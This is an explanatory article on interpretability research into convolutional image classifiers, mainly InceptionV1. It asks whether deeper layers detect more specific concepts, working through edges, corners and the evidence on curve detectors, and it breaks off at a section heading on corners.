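# Do deeper layers of convolutional networks detect more specific concepts? The evidence from corner, curve and object units

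## Convolutional layers and what "concept-specific" can mean

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image by applying small filters at every position, layer after layer. Its best-known use is image classification, in which the network takes a photograph and gives a score to each category on a fixed list, such as dog breeds, vehicles or musical instruments. Engineers choose the number and arrangement of the layers, but training determines what each filter detects. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, so that the scores better match the labels people gave to the training images.

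Nobody designed the filters, so researchers have to find out by experiment what they detect. The usual answer is that early layers detect edges, later layers detect shapes such as corners and curves, and the last layers detect parts of objects and then whole objects. Much of the detailed evidence comes from one network, InceptionV1, which *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced as GoogLeNet. The network sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet image-recognition competition, where it set a new state of the art in 2014.

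### How a convolutional layer works

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A filter is a small block of weights. In InceptionV1's first layer each filter covers 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours, which makes 147 weights. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the number underneath it, adds up the products, and adds one more learned number, the bias. A function with the name ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces a negative result with zero and leaves a positive one alone. In symbols, the response at position (x, y) is

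response(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(u, v, d) · p(sx + u, sy + v, d))

Here w stands for the weights, b for the bias and p for the input values. The sum runs over every position (u, v) in the filter's window and every input grid d. In the first layer, these grids are the three colour channels. The stride s is the number of grid positions the filter moves at a time.

For example, a 3-by-3 filter on a greyscale image might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle, +1 down the right, and a bias of −1. Over a patch with two black columns (value 0) followed by a white one (value 1), the products add up to 3 and the bias lowers this to 2, so the filter responds. Over an even grey patch, the products cancel, leaving only the bias of −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the white column is on the left instead, the total is −4, which also becomes 0. The filter therefore responds to a vertical edge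 with its dark side on the left, but not to the same edge reversed. The bias acts as a threshold, so making it more negative means the filter needs a stronger contrast to respond.

The network applies the same filter at every position of its input, which produces a grid of responses called a channel. A channel together with its filter is a unit (many papers use the term "neuron"). InceptionV1's first layer has 64 units. The next layer takes their 64 grids as input, just as the first layer took three colour grids. A weight in a later layer therefore multiplies a response such as "vertical edge here" instead of a raw pixel value, so a filter can add up edges in a particular arrangement.

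If the picture shifts, the grid of responses shifts with it. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) calls this translation equivariance and attributes it to local connections and shared filters. The responses still depend on where a pattern is, but pooling reduces that dependence somewhat. A max-pooling step keeps only the largest response within a small window of one channel, 3 by 3 in InceptionV1, so a pattern can often move slightly without changing the output. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a review of deep learning that this helps because the parts of a shape vary a little in their relative positions, and recording those positions more coarsely makes the shape easier to detect reliably. Pooling with a stride of 2 also halves the width and height of the grid.

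### How much of the image can affect a unit

The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the input image that can affect its response at one position. Its size follows from the architecture alone. Write k for the width of a layer's window, s for its stride, r for the receptive field in pixels and j for the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's output. Starting from r₀ = 1 and j₀ = 1,

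rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + (kₗ − 1) · jₗ₋₁

jₗ = jₗ₋₁ · sₗ

A window k positions wide extends k − 1 steps beyond its first position, and each step corresponds to j pixels of the original image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, get the same total by working backwards from the output.

Researchers call the first five layers of InceptionV1 conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. The conv2d layers are ordinary convolutions. Each mixed layer is an "Inception module", which runs four branches side by side on the same input and stacks their channels. One branch has 1-by-1 filters, one has 3-by-3 filters, one has 5-by-5 filters, and one pools over 3-by-3 windows before applying 1-by-1 filters. Applying the recursion to the window sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list gives these figures:

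| Step | Window k | Stride s | Spacing j (pixels) | Receptive field r (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| max pooling | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| conv2d1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| max pooling | 3 | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| mixed3a, widest branch | 5 | 1 | 8 | 59 |
| mixed3b, widest branch | 5 | 1 | 8 | 91 |

The increase in receptive field from 7 to 11 pixels comes entirely from pooling, because conv2d1 has 1-by-1 filters. In the mixed layers, the size depends on the branch. Counting the widest route through the layer below, a mixed3a unit has a receptive field of 27, 43 or 59 pixels, and a mixed3b unit has one of 59, 75 or 91. By the same calculation, the widest branch reaches 171 pixels at mixed4a and 235 at mixed4b, which exceeds the 224-pixel width of the input image. The five layers through mixed3b hold 64 + 64 + 192 + 256 + 480 = 1,056 units.

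The size of a unit's receptive field limits what it can detect. No conv2d2 unit can detect a dog that fills the photograph, whatever its weights, because it receives input from a region only 19 pixels wide. A wide receptive field makes an object detector possible but doesn't guarantee one, since a unit that receives input from the whole image may still respond to a colour. In practice, the part of the image that matters to a unit is also smaller than its receptive field. Pixels near the centre of the field have more paths to the unit than pixels at the edge, and Araujo and colleagues cite measurements in which influence falls off from the centre in roughly a bell curve.

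### The standard account, and three meanings of "specific"

In a talk on learning visual representations, LeCun (2009) gave the hierarchy as pixels, edges, textons (small elements of texture), parts, objects and scenes. The 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues assigns the stages to layers. The first layer detects edges at particular orientations, the second detects arrangements of edges, the third may assemble those into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. This account combines two claims, that the kind of thing a unit detects changes with depth and that the network computes each kind from the kind before.

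Both are hypotheses to test, and the layer numbers are approximate. For instance, InceptionV1's second layer cannot assemble edges into a spatial arrangement, because its 1-by-1 filters can only mix the responses of different units at the same position.

Researchers also disagree about whether deeper layers detect objects and their parts. According to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), many take it almost for granted that networks have units for ears or wheels, while others suspect that networks respond mainly to texture and local structure. The dispute is hard to settle by looking at photographs, because a unit for dog fur and a unit for dogs will both respond to most pictures of dogs.

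Part of the trouble is the word "specific", which people use for at least three properties of a unit:

- Semantic level is the kind of thing the unit detects: a colour, an edge, a texture, a shape, a part, an object or a scene.
- Selectivity is how exclusively the unit responds to one kind of thing.
- Invariance is how far the response survives changes in position, size, colour or viewpoint.

A unit can respond to high-level features without being selective for one concept. Unit 55 of mixed4e, a late layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to Olah and colleagues. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) had already found in *Feature Visualization* that it also responds to foxes. Faces and car fronts are about as high-level as parts can be, but the unit is not selective. The images that excite it most contain recognisable whiskers, furry legs and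 shiny bodywork, so it does not seem to respond to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

The curve detectors of mixed3b are the opposite case. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge, but when one of these units responds strongly, the image nearly always contains a curve. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) treats this selectivity, or "purity", as a separate claim from invariance, or "generality", and tests each with its own experiments. Colour, brightness and texture had little effect on the units' responses, but the responses weakened as the curve rotated away from a unit's preferred orientation. A claim of invariance therefore needs to specify which changes it covers.

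Selectivity has a similar problem, because how selective a unit appears depends partly on the label chosen for it. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* reports units in mixed4e that respond to several visually similar things, such as satellite dishes and sombreros. A unit like this is not selective for sombreros, but it might be perfectly selective for some broad, round shape, which would put it at a lower semantic level.

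Depth may therefore affect each property differently. Semantic level could rise through the network while selectivity falls, and tolerance of small shifts could grow while tolerance of rotation does not. LeCun and colleagues write that each stage increases the selectivity and invariance of the representation, meaning all of a layer's units taken together. Their example is a network that distinguishes a Samoyed (a white, wolf-like dog) from a white wolf whatever the pose and background. A layer could support that distinction through combinations of units even if no single unit were selective, so evidence about whole layers is not enough to draw conclusions about single units.

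### How researchers find out what a unit detects

Feature visualisation produces an image that makes a unit respond as strongly as possible. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how the response would change with each pixel, nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one step as

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

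where x is the image, f(x) the unit's response and η the step size. Left unconstrained, this mostly yields high-frequency noise, so researchers add constraints, such as blurring the image or shifting it at random between steps. The method can show what causes a response, because everything that the optimisation adds to the image is there to raise it. It cannot show everything a unit responds to, and a single picture can mislead.

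Unit 143 of mixed4a shows how a single visualisation can make a unit seem to detect a higher-level concept than it does. The first optimised image in *Feature Visualization* contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. But in a set of images optimised to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one curved upwards. Fur texture turned out to be a better description, and the photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

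Dataset examples are real images, or crops of them, which researchers sort by how strongly they activate the unit. They show what the unit responds to, including the weak and moderate responses that optimisation skips, but they cannot distinguish the feature that causes the activation from features that usually appear with it. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one curve detector, unit 379 of mixed3b, show clocks. Cammarata and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at those photographs could mistake it for a clock detector. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects more generally to methods that consider only highly activating images, because some units may have no well-defined function.

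Synthetic stimuli are images that researchers draw or edit themselves. They allow the most direct test of invariance because researchers can vary one property while holding the others fixed. However, researchers cannot draw every possible shape, and clean drawings differ from photographs. Newer work automates parts of this process. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses an AI agent to run small experiments with generated and edited images, such as checking whether a response persists after the agent recolours the picture. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a search procedure to probe the invariances of hidden units in ResNet50, another image classifier, without prior knowledge of what those units detect.

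The weights provide a different kind of evidence, because they show how the network computes a response. A positive weight means that activity in an earlier unit at a certain relative position raises the later unit's response, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. The weights can reveal the arrangement of inputs that drives a unit, but interpreting them requires knowing what the inputs detect. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) add in *Visualizing Weights* that each unit has a long tail of small weights whose combined importance is unknown. Multiplying weights together to connect layers further apart can also hide a strong influence. Some mixed3b units respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail whichever side the fine detail is on. An earlier unit for fine detail raises the response in one case and lowers it in the other, so the multiplied weights cancel.

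Ablation means setting a unit's output to zero and measuring how much worse the network performs. It shows whether performance depends on the unit, but *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* argues that it cannot establish whether the unit encodes the concept that researchers assign to it. Removing a perfectly selective curve detector might barely affect performance if neighbouring units detect nearly the same curves, while removing a unit that responds to both cats and cars could make the network worse at recognising both.

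## From edges to lines and corners

First-layer weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can display them as a small picture and see roughly what a filter detects. This doesn't work for later layers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced a way to trace a later unit's response back to the pixels that produced it, and used it to describe each convolutional layer of a network. In the second layer, they reported units that respond to corners.

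### Tracing a response back to pixels

The network was a modified version of AlexNet, which had set a record in the 2012 ImageNet competition. To examine a unit, Zeiler and Fergus showed the network an image, kept the unit's response at one position, and set every other response in that layer to zero. They then worked back towards the image with a "deconvolutional network", or deconvnet, which repeats three steps for each layer:

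1. Unpooling puts each value back where it came from. For this, the forward pass has to record which position in each pooling window held the largest response. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
2. Rectification sets negative values to zero, as the ReLU does on the forward pass.
3. Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. This spreads each value over the inputs that fed into it, in proportion to their weights.

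The outcome looks like a small piece of the original photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the response stand out.

According to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), using a deconvnet is the same as calculating how a unit's response would change with each pixel, except at the ReLU. If a signal R arrives from the layer above at a unit whose sum before the ReLU was y, the exact calculation passes on R only if y was positive, while the deconvnet passes on R only if R itself is positive. Negative signals come from inputs that lower the response, so a deconvnet picture tends to leave out whatever inhibits a unit. For example, it could show the two edges of a corner, but not a negative weight that stops the unit from responding when one edge continues past the corner.

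For layers 2 to 5, Zeiler and Fergus chose units at random and displayed each unit's nine strongest responses across a set of ImageNet photographs. For layer 1, they could look at the filters directly.

| Layer | What Zeiler and Fergus saw |
|---|---|
| 1 | Edge and stripe patterns, from fine to coarse |
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | Textures such as mesh patterns, and text |
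| 4 | Features of particular classes, such as dog faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

This is close to the standard account, though not every unit fits it. One unit in layer 5, the deepest convolutional layer, detected something closer to a texture than to an object. The photographs that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common, but deconvnet visualizations highlighted the grass in their backgrounds.

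A unit's nine strongest responses are weak evidence that it is selective. A unit whose top nine images all contain corners may respond nearly as strongly to thousands of images that contain only an edge. The descriptions also depend on what the researchers noticed, which *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) identifies as a major limitation of visualisation methods. Zeiler and Fergus ran one independent check. They slid a grey square over some photographs and found that a unit's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in its deconvnet picture. They reported this for layer 5 but not for the corners in layer 2.

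Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) later criticised these pictures in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, arguing that a deconvnet largely recovers the input image. They applied one to VGG-16, another image classifier, with random weights, and it still reproduced a photograph of a cat in fine detail. An untrained network has no cat detectors, so the detail must have come from the photograph. The switches seem to preserve much of this detail, because the deconvnet produced only noise from a small random network until they added a max-pooling layer. Similarly, *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without pooling.

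The criticism probably matters less for layer 2 than for layer 5. Nie and colleagues traced scores back from the network's output through many layers, whereas a path from Zeiler and Fergus's second layer to the pixels passes through only one pooling step. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) also describes small edges and corners in the first two layers of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, but it used the same method and so has the same weaknesses. The deconvnet pictures are good evidence that corners excite some second-layer units, but not that those units respond only to corners.

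### The first five layers of InceptionV1

The online journal Distill later published the Circuits thread, a series of short articles whose contributors set out to examine InceptionV1 unit by unit. A 2020 article in the series sorts all 1,056 units of the first five layers into families. Its evidence includes feature visualisations, dataset examples and the weights connecting each unit to the layers before and after it.

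**conv2d0.** Most of the 64 units in the first layer are either Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or grating at one orientation, or colour-contrast units, which respond where one colour meets a very different one. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the survey, puts their combined share at 85%. The filters are messier than those in other networks. The Circuits researchers suspect this is because the training signal reached the earliest layers only weakly, since InceptionV1 predates techniques that made deep networks easier to train.

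The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with the same weights but opposite signs. Because of the ReLU, a single filter doesn't respond to the reverse of its preferred edge, but the other filter in the pair does.

**conv2d1.** The second layer combines these pairs into "complex Gabor" units, which respond to an edge at one orientation whichever side is dark and roughly wherever it lies within a small region. Let g be the first filter's total before the ReLU. If the biases are zero and the weights equal, adding the two filters gives

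max(0, g) + max(0, −g) = |g|

so the sign of the contrast no longer matters. Position takes one more step. As a striped pattern slides across a Gabor filter, g rises and falls roughly like cos φ, where φ is the position of the stripes as a fraction of a full cycle. The pair's response, |cos φ|, still drops to zero twice per cycle. But a second pair, offset by a quarter of a cycle, responds as |sin φ|, and the sum |cos φ| + |sin φ| never leaves the range from 1 to about 1.41. The combined unit responds at every position.

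The primary visual cortex has the same arrangement, with "simple cells" that are sensitive to the exact position of the stripes and "complex cells" that are not. The second layer increases invariance without raising the semantic level, because a complex Gabor unit still detects an edge, as do the filters that feed it.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, measured this kind of invariance in VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. For each unit they optimised a texture twice as wide as the unit's receptive field, so that crops from anywhere in it would excite the unit. They then compared the unit's response to those crops with its response to images optimised for it directly. Some units responded about as strongly to the crops, so their response hardly depended on the pattern's position. In the early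 layers of ResNet-50, which performs about as well on the same task, they found almost no such units. Training can therefore produce a good classifier that makes little use of complex Gabor units. Across the early and middle layers studied in VGG-19, higher layers also tended to be less tolerant of shifts than lower ones, so this form of invariance does not simply grow with depth.

**conv2d2.** The third layer has 3-by-3 filters and is the first that can combine edges from different positions. About 25% of its 192 units respond more to a single long line than to a patch of stripes. A filter can produce a line unit by adding up edges of the same orientation in a row. If the orientation changes a little from one position to the next, the result is a tiny curve unit, and if it changes abruptly, a corner unit. The survey found both kinds here, along with one unit for a very small circle. Many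 other units respond to colours or to textures such as hatching rather than to shape, and a handful respond when the texture differs between the two sides of their receptive field.

Corners appear in the second layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network but only in the third layer of InceptionV1. This is probably because InceptionV1's second layer, conv2d1, has only 1-by-1 filters, while Zeiler and Fergus's second layer had wider filters that could combine edges from different positions. *Striving for Simplicity* reports that in the network without pooling, even edge filters (Gabor filters) appear only in the third layer.

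The fourth layer, mixed3a, has units for triangles and other angles, which the network computes from the line units of conv2d2. It also has units for larger curves, and for small circles and eyes, which combine early curve units with the tiny circle unit. Other units respond to the absence of colour. Nearly all their large weights are negative and connect to colour units, so any colour in the patch stops them from activating.

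Judging from the outgoing weights, later layers often seem to use the triangle and angle units simply as detectors of several edges, or combine them with many other units to detect the convex boundary of an object. This is surprising if one expects corners to be the building blocks of objects. "Triangle detector" describes the image that excites the unit most, but the rest of the network may not use the triangular shape.

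The fifth layer, mixed3b, has units at several semantic levels. Its boundary units respond to the border between two objects by combining cues such as changes in colour and fineness of detail, usually regardless of which side has which. Besides the curve detectors, the layer has units for spirals, S-shapes, dents in an outline and fur that parts in a particular direction, as well as crude ones for small heads. But it also has units that respond to a spot of one colour surrounded by another, much like units two layers earlier. Many units fit no family. Some of these appear to be early versions of detectors for an animal's body part, but they still respond to many other things.

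### A corner unit worked by hand

A small calculation shows how a unit can detect a corner, and why it rarely does so cleanly. Take a unit with two inputs. The first, e₁, is the response of an earlier unit to a vertical edge running down from a point, and the second, e₂, is the response to a horizontal edge running right from the same point. Both weights are 1, so with a bias b the response is

response = max(0, e₁ + e₂ + b)

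With a bias of −1.2, a corner made of two edges of strength 1 gives 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8. One edge alone gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the unit behaves like a logical AND. With a bias of −0.5, the corner gives 1.5 and the single edge gives 0.5, so the unit still responds most strongly to corners but also weakly to edges.

| Input | Edge strengths | Bias −1.2 | Bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
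| Corner | 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| One edge | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Faint corner | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One strong edge | 2 and 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Real units look more like the right-hand column. The Circuits researchers found that the line, curve and corner units of conv2d2 still respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shapes. In the table, the stricter bias removes the response to an ordinary edge but also makes the unit miss a faint corner, which may be why training produces a compromise. With either bias, the unit cannot distinguish a corner from a single edge with twice the contrast, because it only receives the sum.

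Negative weights can better separate corners from straight edges. Suppose the unit has a third input, e₃, for a horizontal edge running left from the same point, with a weight of −1. A straight horizontal edge through the point now adds and subtracts equal amounts, so the response is zero at any contrast. The corner, which has no edge on the left, still gives 1.5 with a bias of −0.5. A fourth input could cancel a continuing vertical edge in the same way. But an edge that stops at the point would still produce 0.5.

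The inputs also determine how much the corner can vary. If e₁ and e₂ come from simple Gabor filters, a black square on white and a white square on black need different corner units, but with complex Gabor units as inputs, one corner unit can detect both. Cadena and colleagues describe a hypothetical unit of this kind that detects a top-left corner and tolerates small shifts of either edge. They predict that if two different images each excite such a unit strongly, the average of the two images should excite it too. Many of the shape-sensitive units in VGG-19 passed this test, which fits the idea that they combine position-tolerant edges but doesn't show that any of them detects corners.

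### How much researchers know about corner units

The direct evidence that InceptionV1 has corner units is thin. Researchers mostly chose the label by looking at visualisations, example images and weights. The Circuits researchers describe their families of units as ad hoc and say they gave some units only a few minutes of attention. Distill published a series of three articles on curve units and one article on units that respond to a change from fine to coarse detail, but none on corner units. *Zoom In* mentions units for sharp corners mainly to distinguish them from curve detectors. Nobody appears to have measured how a corner unit's response varies with the angle, contrast and position of a drawn corner in as much detail as researchers have for curve units.

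Even edge detection can look less clear-cut in controlled tests than the pictures suggest. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested how well single units of VGG-16 could distinguish edges from noise. No unit in the second layer could do so well. In the third, 60.9% of units beat chance for edges of at least one orientation, but only 18.0% reached 75% accuracy. These figures are upper bounds because the experimenters used the test data to choose each unit's threshold.

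The nearest thing to a quantitative test for corners comes from Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, who also used VGG-16. They estimated the two most prominent edge orientations in the part of each photograph that a unit receives, and treated the pair as a stand-in for a corner. They then calculated how much the unit's response reveals about that pair:

score = I(X; Y) / H(X)

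Here X is the pair of orientations and Y is the unit's response. H(X) is the uncertainty about the pair before the response is known, and the mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing the response reduces that uncertainty. The score is 0 if the response gives no information about the orientations and 1 if it determines them completely. Muratore and colleagues averaged the score over 200 units per layer, using 400 photographs with strong corners for each unit.

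In VGG-16, corner information peaked in the fifth convolutional layer, then fell and levelled off in the middle of the network. An untrained copy had no such peak, so training must have produced it. By the recursion for receptive fields, a unit in the fifth layer covers 24 pixels across, close to the 19 pixels of conv2d2. The two networks thus seem to represent corners at a similar scale, though VGG-16 reaches that scale after five layers and the other network after three.

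The result gives less support to the idea that corners follow edges. Information about a single dominant orientation also peaked in the fifth layer, although it faded faster afterwards. This may be partly due to the measure, because a unit that responds to only one of the two edges still carries some information about the pair. The stand-in for corners is also loose, because two edges that cross, or that lie in different parts of the patch without touching, count the same as two that meet in a corner. And an average over 200 units cannot show whether a few are dedicated corner detectors or many carry a little information each.

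Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, looked for the families without sorting units by hand. The method is a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Gorton recorded the activity of mixed3b for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each image, then trained the second network to predict the activity for all 32 from the activity for the original alone. Gorton counted two of the resulting features as similar if one resembled a rotated or mirrored copy of the other. When mapped by similarity, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families in the Circuits survey, including one labelled "divots and corners".

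This makes it less likely that the corner family is just a product of how people sorted the units, although Gorton still had to look at the features to name the cluster. The features are directions that can span several units, so the result doesn't show that any single unit detects corners. The features in the cluster formed a spectrum from angular to curved, which suggests that sharp corners and rounded bends may differ by degree in this layer.

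A later layer can also use corners as evidence against a shape. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, studied a unit in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer that responds to concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs in many sizes and rotations, along with matching right-angle corners. The arcs mostly excited the unit, but the corners all gave negative values. To trace the inhibition, the researchers removed the connections that contributed least to the unit's response to one particular corner. The remaining connections still inhibited the unit for corners of other sizes, but not for corners at most other rotations. The sets of connections kept for two different rotations shared less than a tenth of their connections. For this one unit, at least, corners help to distinguish a circle from a square.

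## What curve detectors respond to

Researchers have measured curve detectors in more detail than corner units. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors in mixed3b but spent months. They chose curves partly because researchers dispute whether networks detect meaningful features at all, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers agree early units detect. Curves are also easy to draw, which makes controlled tests possible. For experiments that needed manual work, the researchers studied only unit 379 and expected the main results to hold for the other nine.

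A unit could "respond to curves" in several senses, so they made four separate claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves cause the response, not something that often appears with them | Optimised images, and tracing responses to photographs back to earlier units |
| Purity | The units have no second function | Hand-labelled photographs from the whole range of responses |
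| Generality | The units respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Drawn curves |
| Family | Together, the units cover every orientation | Rotated photographs and drawn curves |

### Whether curves cause the response

When the researchers optimised images to excite the units, they got curves every time, even when they also rewarded differences between the images. The same check had shown that the supposed dog's head in unit 143 of mixed4a was fur texture. According to Olah and colleagues, the units respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. A mixed3b unit's receptive field, up to 91 pixels wide, has room for at least a quarter of such a circle.

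An optimised image shows only the peak of a unit's response. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved that, for any unit, another function could share its most and least exciting images but respond very differently to the images in between. They also compared the activity that optimised images and photographs of the same class produced in an ordinary InceptionV1. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two patterns of activity were about as dissimilar as those produced by photographs of different classes. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore ideas but not to confirm them. Their comparison used optimised images for last-layer units only, so it doesn't directly count against the images for curve detectors.

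People may also learn less from these images than researchers assume. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy excited a given InceptionV1 unit more. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 60% without help, 68% after looking at optimised images for the unit, and 66–67% after looking at other kinds of example, such as photographs that strongly excited it. The experiment probably included no curve detectors, because it sampled units from the 3-by-3 and pooling branches and most curve detectors are in the 5-by-5 branch. A curve is also easier to recognise than many of the patterns in optimised images. Still, the result is a reason to want evidence from photographs as well.

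Cammarata and colleagues got that evidence by tracing the unit's response to a photograph back one layer. Each mixed3a unit's contribution is its response multiplied by its weight, an approximation that, as Olah and colleagues point out, ignores a ReLU inside the branch. Cammarata and colleagues then optimised a new image to excite the mixed3a units in proportion to the size of their contributions, whether positive or negative. This image shows which structures in the photograph raised or lowered the response.

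These images showed curves, which counts against the idea that unit 379 is really a clock detector.

### Whether the units respond only to curves

Unit 379 is inactive most of the time. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200 and is positive in only about 11% of cases. Among those cases, stronger responses are exponentially rarer.

To see which images produce each level of response, the researchers sampled images from the whole range. The strongest responses came from curves similar to the optimised image, and the weakest positive ones from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Totals near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45° away from the preferred orientation. The most negative totals came from curves rotated further than that, so a curve that bends the wrong way inhibits the unit rather than simply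 being ignored.

Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each interval of 100 on the response scale, so strong responses were much better represented than they would be in a random sample. There were four labels:

- A curve has roughly the unit's preferred orientation and crosses most of the image.
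- An imperfect curve is similar but has a significant defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc.
- An opposing curve differs from the preferred orientation by more than 45°.
- An unrelated image contains no curve.

The strength of the unit's response separated the labels well, and nearly all the images that excited it strongly were curves. But many images that activated the unit had neither of the first two labels, and such images account for most of the weak responses across the whole dataset.

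The researchers think that Cammarata missed curves in many of these images. Looking at hundreds of curves in a row produced afterimages, which made it hard to tell a faint curve from an illusion. When the researchers traced the responses back to mixed3a, they found subtle curves in many of the disputed images. They concluded that in such cases the unit was better at detecting curves than a person.

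That may be right, but the method isn't a neutral way to settle the disagreement. It builds its images from what excites the mixed3a units that feed the curve detector. Many of those units detect lines and curves themselves, so the images would tend to show something curved whenever the curve detector responded. The labels also came from one person, one of the study's authors. A second labeller could have shown how often people disagree about faint curves.

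A precision-recall curve is the usual way to summarise a detector's performance. Precision is the share of the detector's responses that are correct, and recall is the share of real examples it finds. The curve plots precision against recall at different thresholds for how strong a response must be to count. Cammarata and colleagues didn't provide such a curve because they expected labelling errors to dominate the recall figure.

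Labelling errors can make the unit's recall look much lower than it is. Suppose the unit receives a million image patches and is inactive for 890,000 of them. If a labeller wrongly marks 1% of those as curves, the unit appears to have missed 8,900 curves. If it also responds strongly to all 1,000 real curves, its measured recall is 1,000 out of 9,900, or about 10%, even though it missed nothing. This is a good reason to distrust the study's recall figure, but it also means we can't tell from the study what share of the curves in ordinary photographs the unit misses.

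Instead, the researchers weighted each response by its size. A unit's expected activation is its average response across the dataset,

E[a] = ∫ a · p(a) da

where p(a) is the probability density of a response of size a. The contribution of responses of that size is a · p(a), so cases in which the unit is inactive contribute nothing and strong responses count for more than weak ones. If positive responses follow an exponential distribution with mean τ, the share of them that exceeds a level t is

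e^(−t/τ)

but their share of the expected activation is

(1 + t/τ) · e^(−t/τ)

At three times the mean, for example, only 5% of positive responses are that strong, but they supply 20% of the total.

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's expected activation. The researchers consider the measure conservative because later steps such as max pooling give strong responses even more influence. They attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. Still, 55% is modest for a unit described as pure, and it would be lower without the imperfect curves.

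The evidence that curve detectors respond only to curves is much stronger for high activations than for low ones. Any other kind of image that strongly excited the units would have to be rare, or it would have appeared in the labelled sample. Olah and colleagues accept that some rare kind of image other than curves could still excite them.

### Responses to drawn curves

Photographs aren't labelled with the radius and orientation of every curve, so the researchers drew their own curves, varying both properties, and recorded each unit's response to every combination. The best drawings resembled the optimised images and raised the response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. With an exponential distribution, a response that large is less improbable than it would be with a normal distribution, but it still shows that a plain drawn curve can strongly excite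 the units without a clock, wheel or other object around it.

The units responded to a wide range of radii, and to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter. A tight arc contains more directions than a gentle arc of the same length, so some part of it is more likely to match the unit's preferred curve. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians, so a 90-pixel arc turns through about 86° at a radius of 60 pixels but only 17° at a radius of 300. A full circle contains every orientation of curve. A straight edge is like a curve of infinite radius, and the units responded to it only partially and within a narrow band of orientations.

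Filling in the shapes or changing their colours made little difference, although the units responded a little more when the two sides of a curve had different colours.

Curve detectors were also surprisingly fragile. Changes in orientation or radius that a person could barely notice sometimes shifted a response by several standard deviations. The researchers found the same problem as early as the Gabor units of conv2d1. Since they had varied only these two properties, they expected that changing individual pixels could cause worse failures. A unit can therefore tolerate large changes in radius or colour and still be sensitive to tiny ones.

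Another oddity is that short lines perpendicular to the curve, on either side of it, raise the response. Cammarata and colleagues call this "combing", and they found it in line units too. They suggest several explanations:

- Many curves in photographs have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
- The lines may help later units detect fur.
- They may increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings.
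- They may be a side effect of how the network builds the detector, with no use of their own.

None of these explanations has clear support over the others. The effect was strong enough that when the researchers used the units to trace curves in photographs, the tracings had stray lines sticking out of them. It also complicates the claim that the units respond purely to curves. If the first explanation is right, the units detect something closer to "the rim of a wheel or clock" than to a plain curve, although they also respond without the extra lines.

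In a follow-up paper, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve detectors by setting the weights by hand. These responded to drawn curves much like the learned units, so a fairly simple procedure for detecting curves is enough to explain most of the responses to drawings. The result doesn't rule out a second function that appears only with photographs.

### How a curve detector responds to a corner

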